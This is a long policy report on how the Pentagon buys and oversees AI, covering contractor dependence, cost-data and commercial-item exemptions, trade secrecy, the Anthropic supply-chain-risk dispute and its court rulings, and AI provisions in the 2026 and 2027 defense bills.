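In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit gave vendors worksheets with questions about how they measured performance and prevented tampering. A year later its own review found that contractors often left out sensitive information, and sometimes basic details about how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers, so it was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." The unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025.

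### How large the new companies are

In fiscal year 2025, Palantir took in $903 million from defense and Anduril took in $912 million. Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion, matching either company's yearly total every five days. RTX, the second-largest contractor, took in $35 billion, matching it every ten days.

Palantir's defense revenue has grown about 60-fold since 2011, when it was $15 million, and Anduril's has grown about 34-fold since 2019, when it was $27 million. Investors expect much more growth. In early February 2026, Palantir's market value was $324 billion, higher than that of four of the five largest traditional contractors, though Palantir also has many civilian customers. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in a funding round the same year.

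Revenue understates how much the military depends on Palantir, because other suppliers build on its software. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes software that pilots drones, rely on Palantir for key components. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. The Army has merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement. Toh and Ayoub worry that the Pentagon will replace its dependence on a few aircraft and missile makers with dependence on a few software makers.

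### Certified cost data

Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after learning that contractors, mostly in defense, had overcharged the government. The law covers contracts above a certain value when competition does not set the price, such as when only one company makes an engine part. The company must disclose its costs and certify that the figures are "accurate, complete and current." If they are wrong, the government can demand a lower price.

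Congress raised the threshold from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million by 2025. Inflation alone would have brought it to a little over $1 million. A high threshold also makes it easier to split a large purchase into pieces that each fall below it. According to Toh and Ayoub, the spare parts supplier TransDigm avoided providing certified data for 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits.

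Reformers argue that the paperwork keeps new suppliers away. A start-up may have no accountant who can work out how much of the cost of an engineer's training to assign to one contract. The rule also suits software poorly, because the cost of a copy is a bad guide to a fair price when the first copy costs $50 million to develop and the second costs almost nothing. The Pentagon blames the law for slowing its contracts and wants to rely more on the "competitive pressures of the market."

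Toh and Ayoub reply that companies already track most of these costs and can bill the government for reporting them. Their best evidence against the reformers is that Congress has already exempted "nontraditional" contractors, which do not usually work for the military. Newcomers therefore have little to gain from looser rules, though a growing start-up might worry about losing the exemption. Established companies would benefit more, and competition cannot hold down the price of a part that only one of them makes.

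Officials can learn little about safety directly from cost data. An official could know what Palantir pays its engineers without knowing how often their software misidentifies a truck as a launcher.

### Products that count as commercial

Commercial products are exempt from the rule on cost data, on the theory that a company with many civilian customers has to charge a competitive price. In the 1990s Congress widened the definition to include products "of a type" that civilians use, even if a company developed them mainly for the military. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine qualified as commercial.

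The Pentagon has used this exemption for Maven licenses and for the Navy's purchases of Anduril's sea drones. This has some basis, since Palantir sells similar software to businesses that manage supply chains, and Anduril says it builds the drones from off-the-shelf parts. But no civilian customer needs software that handles classified intelligence and proposes targets for air strikes, so contracting officers have no market price for a close equivalent.

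The reformers' argument about new suppliers is stronger here than for cost data in general. A company with a finished product and a price list may refuse to set up a separate accounting system for one customer. The military would then have to do without the product or pay a traditional contractor to imitate it.

The exemption can affect safety as well as price. The government usually buys commercial software under the license the seller offers the public. Ordinary customers can rarely see the training data or publish their own test results, and the Army won't be able to either unless the government negotiates for those rights.

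### Other transaction agreements

Congress created other transaction agreements for the Pentagon in 1989 as an experiment. They were meant to attract universities and other outsiders to build prototypes, so they are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, including the rule on certified cost data. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to buy software by default through either these agreements or a special route for commercial products.

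The agreements can be very large. The Army used one for its $22 billion headset contract. The Pentagon also used them for its 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which were worth up to $800 million in total.

The argument for these agreements is that a small company can negotiate a contract it understands instead of accepting a thick set of standard clauses. That probably brings in some suppliers. But most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors, which often qualify because the law defines "nontraditional" broadly. Some of that money may reach small companies through subcontracts, though that is hard to check. About half of the agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and public records do not always show which members took part or how much each received.

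Companies can also keep more of the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop. This can make repairs slower and more expensive, since the military may have to go back to the original supplier. But the Pentagon doesn't have to give these rights away. Because many of the terms are negotiable, a well-prepared official could demand more access to a model's training data than a standard contract would provide. The official would need time and technical help, however, and Hegseth has put speed first.

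### The triple black box

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, describes AI in national security as a "double black box." Even the developers of an AI system may struggle to explain its output, and the government keeps its use of the system secret. Toh and Ayoub call it a triple black box because companies also treat the details of their products as trade secrets.

Suppose a missile hits the six pipe trucks behind the market, and the drivers' families want to know why. The engineers may be unable to explain why the program labeled the trucks as launchers. The military will probably classify the record of the decision. If a reporter requests the program's test results under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon can refuse by claiming they contain confidential commercial information. An investigator with a security clearance could read the classified record but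 might still have no right to see the training data.

Trade secrecy is easier to change than other kinds of secrecy because the Pentagon agrees to much of it when it signs a contract. By contrast, engineers cannot simply decide to make a neural network easy to explain, and the military has to keep some secrets to protect its sources. Toh and Ayoub ask the military to publish only basic facts, such as how it uses an AI system, whether anyone has tested the system adequately, and what the contractors do.

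Public databases list the value of a Pentagon contract but little about its purpose, and nothing about whether the product worked. If the Pentagon buys through a reseller, the database may not name the company that made the software. Classified contracts do not appear. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon removed some contracts from public view, including ones for drone and satellite surveillance.

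### The Army's battlefield network

Early in the F-35 program, the Pentagon put Lockheed Martin in charge of maintaining the fighter, and the Pentagon has had trouble overseeing repairs and controlling costs ever since. Toh and Ayoub fear that the Pentagon is creating the same dependence on suppliers for its software.

The Brennan Center's most concrete evidence is a September 2025 memo in which the Army warned of "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system. Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors had developed the system, which was vulnerable to disloyal users, outside attacks and data leaks. The Army blamed the system's "black box" nature, which kept it from controlling what users could see or do.

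The Army says the problems were "mitigated immediately," which could mean that the companies fixed them or only made them less dangerous. Either way, someone in the Army noticed the flaws, put them in writing and got a response, so this is also an example of oversight working. It would be more worrying if the Army had needed the companies' permission to look for flaws.

### Scale AI and the tests

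Scale AI started out labeling the data that other companies use to train AI, and the Army has paid it more than $100 million for such work since 2021. It also has a contract to build prototype language models for planning missions. The Pentagon has relied on the same company to develop a framework for testing language models in military use.

Scale AI could bias such a framework without being dishonest. If its own models summarize reports well but handle Persian slang poorly, its staff might write 500 test questions about summaries and ten about slang because they know more about summaries. Meta owns 49 percent of Scale AI, so Meta's models might benefit too.

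It was sensible for the Pentagon to ask AI companies for help with testing, because its own testers lacked AI expertise and the companies that build language models know a lot about how those models fail. Letting companies design a test is also different from letting them grade their own models. The Pentagon could ask independent experts to review the framework, then write the questions itself and keep them secret, but it has cut the staff of the office best placed to supervise this.

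Some industry leaders want to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software properly. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration letting Boeing oversee some of its own safety work, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is a fair warning about self-certification, but it applies less well to Scale AI's work.

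### Anthropic's two conditions

In these cases the companies had information or control that the Pentagon lacked. Anthropic went further and tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its product.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," meaning the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force.

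In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

Neither condition appears to have barred officers from using Claude to help choose targets, as they did in Iran, provided that people made the final decisions. The conditions also did not clearly interfere with anything the Pentagon was already doing with weapons. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

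Anthropic could not have enforced its terms by technical means. It had no access to the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. If an official had used Claude to spy on Americans, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

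Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. He signed a formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

### The court rulings

According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the law on supply chain risks. Congress wrote that law in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage by an "adversary."

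The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its technology chief, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party." The government later conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, but the District Court doubted that this distrust was sincere. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

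Michael's memo closely resembles Toh and Ayoub's warning about software that the military cannot inspect. If that was the problem, though, the remedy would have been to demand more information from every supplier, because removing Anthropic left the Pentagon with other companies' software that it could not inspect either.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges also held that Hegseth had acted within the Constitution and that balancing the risks of new technology was his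 responsibility. At the May hearing, the two judges in the majority had already questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The two decisions can coexist in practice. Lin ruled against the designation under the older law and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The appeals court left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems and its supply chain under the newer law. Lin's preliminary injunction and an earlier appeals court order also concerned different designations, although the Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the order had undone the injunction. The judges do disagree about the Constitution, since Lin found illegal retaliation in much the same events.

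Government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's broadest claim. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. A contractor could even use it, under a general license, to write software for a military system.

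The Pentagon has not otherwise softened its position. A week after Lin's ruling, a top official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

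The full D.C. Circuit may well agree to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's conditions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The courts are deciding whether the government can go beyond ending its purchases and punish a company for refusing its terms.

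### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters cannot remove the head of a company as they can a president. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. An analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation, but it also found that the government had some reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier.

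Michael gave the best example of this worry in a statement to the court. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Michael imagines a case where the Pentagon has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile, which is too little time to make that call.

People who like Anthropic's conditions might object to limits set by another supplier, such as a refusal to let the military use its software to defend an ally.

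The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could "pull the plug" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026) is less convincing. The company could not switch off a model that the military had already installed. It could refuse to supply the next version, which might matter soon because models improve every few months. But any supplier can do that when a contract ends, whatever its views on surveillance.

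Anthropic's main argument is that "all lawful uses" allows too much when the law is out of date. Congress has passed no law on how the Pentagon may use AI models. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, which lets it avoid seeking a warrant. An analyst might need days to trace one person's visits to a clinic, a church and a union hall, while an AI model could do the same for a whole city overnight. Amodei told Michael that legislators had not foreseen this when they wrote the existing laws.

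The law leaves gaps on weapons too. Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and Hegseth can rewrite it. Amodei objected to using Claude in such weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable, though he also thought autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense. A company can set safety limits on the use of its product without claiming to run its customer's operations. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values," so Hegseth had some grounds for seeing them as more than a product warning.

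Amodei is right about the gaps, but a private contract is a weak way to fill them. The protection ends when the contract does, or when the company changes its mind. The people the contract is supposed to protect cannot sue to enforce it, and they would probably never learn that someone had broken it.

### What the other companies accepted

The other model makers accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and by then the Pentagon had certified xAI's Grok for classified work. OpenAI announced its own deal around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

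OpenAI may have kept some protection, since it had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer" for its models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was criticizing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its government business.

If such a layer is software that refuses certain requests, it could operate inside a classified system where no outsider can watch, an advantage over Anthropic's terms, which relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. But blocking a lawful request would seem to break a promise to allow all lawful uses, so the layer might stop only what the law already forbids. It would then do nothing about the gaps in the law that worried Amodei.

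Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, speaking for themselves and not their employers. One supplier's limits have little effect while its competitors will sell without them. The Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse conditions that all the leading companies insisted on, but a few executives would then be setting rules for the military, which is what Hegseth objected to.

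## The report's recommendations and what Congress has done

Toh and Ayoub address most of their recommendations to Congress and a few to the White House and the Pentagon. Only Congress can repeal a law, whereas a company's contract with the Pentagon can end and a defense secretary can rewrite the department's directives. The table covers the recommendations that deal most directly with weapons, software and contracts.

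| Who should act | Recommendation | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Strengthen the Biden-era rules on high-impact AI, limit waivers to one year and publish more about each system | Trump rescinded the rules in June |
| Pentagon | Expand the testing office so that it can test more AI programs | The office had regained 15 civilian positions by January but was still far below its earlier size |
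| Pentagon | Keep the testing office independent and keep publishing its annual reports | The office published a report in March, then removed the links to 25 years of reports in July |
| Pentagon | Negotiate for the data needed to audit commercial AI | No general policy of doing so appears to be public |
| Congress | Write risk management rules for military AI into law | Both chambers have drafted some, but neither set is law |
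| Congress | Investigate autonomous weapons, define "appropriate" human judgment and ban weapons that do not allow it | A Senate committee's bill contains a partial definition and a ban |
| Congress | Limit waivers of senior review to genuine emergencies, give them an end date, and consider senior review for some semi-autonomous weapons | The Pentagon has to report waivers, but the grounds for them are as broad as before |
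| Congress | Require certified cost data on contracts above $750,000 and define commercial products more narrowly | The 2026 defense law went the other way, raising the threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts made after 30 June 2026 |
| Congress | Ask GAO to review how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil liberties when it uses AI | GAO's October review dealt with the Pentagon's AI principles instead |

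Toh and Ayoub's other requests to Congress reach well beyond weapons:

- Congress should stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, pass a consumer privacy law, and adapt surveillance law to AI.
- It should set up a commission to study whether the military needs its own foundation models, separate from the ones companies sell to everyone else.
- It should hire technical experts of its own, because it has relied more on industry since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment.
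- It should tighten the rules on campaign finance, lobbying and conflicts of interest.

The White House was reviewing Biden's rules when the report came out, and Toh and Ayoub hoped it would bring those rules closer to the ones for civilian agencies. Civilian agencies had to support their assessments of an AI system with "specific metrics and qualitative analysis," but this was optional for the military. A military office could therefore say that a targeting program's benefits outweighed its risks without measuring either. The Pentagon could still adopt the civilian requirement in the governance policy that Trump's June memorandum calls for.

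### What the 2026 defense law requires

Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, the defense policy law, on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so lawmakers can use it to pass AI rules that might never get a vote on their own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 law. Many of them are meant to speed up the use of AI.

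Even critics of the Pentagon welcome some of that speed. The law sets "mandatory timelines" for the officials who decide whether cloud software is secure enough to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Slow security certification is the delay that Kane and Chaudhry most wanted to shorten.

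Two provisions could become important safeguards. Section 1535 requires a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, assess what rivals such as China might do with it, and propose a policy that keeps people in charge of decisions and prevents misuse.

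The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that it had been set up or had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have been working without one. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee.

The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has to meet only once every three months, so even if the Pentagon set it up on time, it may have met just three or four times by then. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members already run large parts of the Pentagon and may hand the work to subordinates who cannot settle a dispute between, for example, the Army and the technology chief. The committee continues until the end of 2027, but Congress set it no deadlines after January.

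Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models. A team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer must develop standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles, and decide how closely to examine each model based on the risk of its use. The Pentagon had to form the team by 1 June 2026 and brief Congress within 30 days. It is unclear whether it met either deadline. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems.

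These dates are late because Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. The military could adopt and replace several generations of a model before anyone has to assess one under the framework.

The definition of a major system also excludes any system that fewer than 500 people in the Pentagon use in a year. A program that helps 40 officers rank targets for air strikes would not qualify, even though an assistant that helps 600 clerks write travel requests would. The definition leaves out systems used only for research and testing as well. The team could choose to cover smaller systems, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

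The law also requires security standards for military AI, including protection against tampering with a model or its training data. The Pentagon has to weigh the benefits of these standards against how much they would slow AI development. It was due to give Congress a progress report by 16 June.

### Where the 2027 bill stands

Congress had not enacted the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026, and no House-Senate compromise appears to be public. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only documents for the House bill.

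The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, a motion to begin work on the bill in the full Senate failed because it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Democrats blocked the bill over the administration's handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), and not over the AI provisions.

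The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The committee had approved it by 44 to 12 in June, but before the final vote the House attached an unrelated measure on proof of citizenship for voters. This gives Senate Democrats another reason to object.

Congress made little visible progress in the fall. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the final law.

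The bill could still pass despite the delay. On average, Congress has finished the NDAA 45 days into the fiscal year, and 5 December was day 65. But Congress did not finish the 2026 law until day 78. The House approved the compromise version of that law on 10 December, and Trump signed it eight days later.

### What the two bills would change

Section 1647 of the Senate committee's bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." According to Just Security, this means they must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, comply with the law, and understand the situation in which the weapon is operating. The bill also requires training in how to question and override an AI system. These requirements would give reviewers something more specific to check than the undefined phrase about human judgment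 in Directive 3000.09.

The bill would still let Pentagon officials sort systems into two levels of risk and decide how much human judgment each level needs. Neither chamber's bill specifies how much time or information a person needs to check a target. If a planner approved the pipe trucks after 20 seconds, the military might claim that it had met the standard because the planner could have intervened.

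**Autonomous weapons.** *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate bill would write the directive's review process into law. Hegseth could then no longer abolish senior review by issuing a new directive. The bill would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. An earlier bill with the same ban would have let the defense secretary waive it in "extraordinary circumstances," but the committee left out the waiver.

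The Senate bill would also ban the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Senator Gillibrand had proposed banning the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the bill does not include that ban.

The House bill is much looser on autonomous weapons. Section 1089 requires the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for using them. The doctrine must ensure "compliance with safety and legal requirements," which the military already has to follow.

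The House's largest change concerns AI in targeting. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. This would very probably bring the Maven Smart System under the directive. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, called it a "big change," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

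In the example of the six trucks, the directive would then apply even if the faulty program ran at headquarters and not inside a drone. The Pentagon would have to set rules for testing the program, training its users and tracing its recommendations. But it would write those rules itself, and the House does not require top officials to approve each system. Trump's June memorandum already ordered Hegseth to update the directive, so the House would mainly specify which subjects the update must cover.

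The Senate bill also covers AI used in targeting and would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. This provision might help investigators more than any other in either bill. After a strike like the one in Minab, they could use the records to check whether the software had proposed the target, how old the information was and what warnings the staff had seen.

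Both bills call for a system to record AI failures. The Senate bill would include near misses, such as when an analyst notices that a supposed launcher is a bus. Near misses are especially useful because the people involved can still explain what happened, and nobody has been hurt.

**Independent testing.** The Senate bill would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." For drones, that should include testing against enemies who jam signals or disguise vehicles. The provision would help carry out Toh and Ayoub's recommendation, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

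The House bill requires the updated directive to cover testing but leaves the details to the Pentagon. A draft section that the House Armed Services Committee considered would create regional testing centers and a list of government, university and company facilities that the military could use. That could ease the shortage of test sites but would not give the independent office more staff.

The proposals are weakest on civilian harm. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills on military AI would consistently require an assessment of the danger to civilians before the military used a system. None would require investigators to examine AI's role after a strike. One of these bills would require a civilian harm office in the Pentagon's policy branch, but Just Security's comparison of the House and Senate NDAAs mentions no minimum staff for the civilian harm program in either.

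### The AWARE Act and other separate bills

Toh and Ayoub name one bill as a starting point for Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act. Introduced by Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, it would require the Pentagon to submit annual reports on the risks of its AI weapons. These reports would help Congress ask better questions but would not stop the Pentagon from using a weapon that performed badly. The bill does not appear to have advanced.

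Senators introduced several more ambitious bills in May and June 2026, mostly to influence the NDAA. None appears to have become law separately.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons and Jack Reed, Democrats | Certification, testing and review of autonomous weapons; the main source for the Senate committee's text |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly, Democrat | Weapon designs that help operators understand and control them; the committee used large parts of it |
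| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin, Democrat | Bans on three uses of AI; the committee adopted all three |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | A named commander who is accountable for each attack or type of attack |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand, Democrat | Audits and extra human review when an AI system gives uncertain results |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills and judgment |

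Slotkin's three bans cover nuclear launches, some domestic surveillance, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June. Less than two weeks later, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly had added a provision on human authority to the defense bill. His separate bill could therefore influence the law even if it never passes.

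Schiff's bill has the strongest testing rules. It would require trials with a realistic number of civilians present, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the system, so it would cover the fast-track programs that the testing office often does not oversee. For the launcher-recognition software, testers would have to include buses, delivery trucks and people in the trial as well as launchers in an empty desert.

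The bill by Kelly and Cotton addresses automation bias most directly. An analyst who has spent years approving Maven's suggestions may become worse at finding targets without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify which jobs carry this risk and where AI improves people's judgment instead.

Representative Valerie Foushee filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it. It would also bar spending on advanced AI that the defense secretary has found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control.

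### The arguments over writing the rules into law

The administration does not appear to have answered the AI provisions one by one, but its general objection is clear from Hegseth's January memorandum, which declares that "speed wins." The disagreement is less partisan than it might seem. Many Democrats also want speed, and the *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, from the committee's Democrats, praises the House bill for helping the military to "innovate and field capabilities faster." The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, while its Republican majority accepted rules written mostly by Democrats.

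One objection is that a law about AI will soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues accept this as a reason against Congress setting detailed performance standards. If Congress had required software in 2024 to recognize 85 percent of tanks, just above the soldiers' score in the tests Bloomberg reported, the target might have been hard for Maven to meet then and very easy a few years later. The military could still have cited it as proof that its software was safe.

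Congress can avoid this by requiring a comparison with human performance instead of setting a number. Under Slotkin's bill, the defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons only if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. This standard would stay useful as the technology improved. Congress can also amend its rules in each year's NDAA, although it may not do so on time, as shown by a bill stuck in the Senate over Iran.

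Definitions can cause trouble even if the technology doesn't change. The directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves. The text of a 2026 Senate bill, S. 4697, refers to weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without an operator. Read literally, the word "or" could make the bill's definition cover a drone that finds a truck and waits for permission to fire. The Pentagon could correct such a mistake in a directive within weeks, while Congress might need a year to correct it in a law.

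A second objection is that the rules would restrict commanders too much. The Senate bill would require ways for people to intervene and take manual control. These would be hard to provide on a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed, which is when autonomy is most useful. A sensible rule would let such a drone meet the requirement by stopping on its own after a set time or outside a set area, as the directive already allows.

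The senators who want rules have recognized this problem. Coons and Reed's bill exempts weapons that the defense secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if a person supervises them continuously, Congress has been told, and Congress does not object. Gillibrand's bill lets the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some systems for security reasons. Exceptions like these might suit a ship's defenses against missiles. But the official who decides whether a weapon is safer would also be the one who wants to use it, so independent test results would be important.

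The third objection concerns China. Sankar and other advocates of speed think the United States has already lost its ability to deter rivals because of regulation, and that more rules would make that worse. Toh and Ayoub reply that good rules would help the military adopt AI, because soldiers and the public would trust it more. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence that distrust is what slows adoption now.

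A better reply is that most of these provisions would require the Pentagon to find out whether its drones work, without limiting how many it buys. An untested drone that loses its signal over the Taiwan Strait would not deter anyone. But testing takes time, and the objection is serious if a review delays a weapon by a year when the military needs it in six months. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the delay the Senate's rules would cause.

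### The civilian harm program as a warning

Even a clear law may have little effect if the Pentagon does not want to carry it out. Congress kept the law requiring the Civilian Protection Center, but the Center shrank from about 40 people to nine, and the Pentagon maintained that it was complying.

The law kept Hegseth from closing the Center outright. Nine people can keep records and train others, and rebuilding an office is easier than starting a new one. But the law set no minimum staffing level and imposed no penalty, so the Pentagon could cut most of the program without formally ending it.

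The same could happen to the new AI provisions. The Pentagon could satisfy a requirement for a failure database by assigning one officer to work on it one afternoon a week. The steering committee could deliver a report that avoids the difficult questions. The testing office could approve test plans for dozens of autonomous weapons but have no staff available to observe the trials.

Money for 2027 is also uncertain. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on 23 November that Congress had still not settled that year's defense spending. Senator Coons, who helped write the Senate's AI rules, is well placed to seek money for them because he is also the top Democrat on the panel that drafts the Senate's defense spending bill.

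To make a duty harder to ignore, Congress could set a minimum number of staff for the Center and the testing office, and give each a separate budget line to show whether the Pentagon had spent the money. It could also withhold money for programs the Pentagon values more. The Senate's NDAA would hold back part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's funding until overdue reports arrive. Congress could do the same with new autonomous weapons, releasing the last of the money only after the testing office has published its results.
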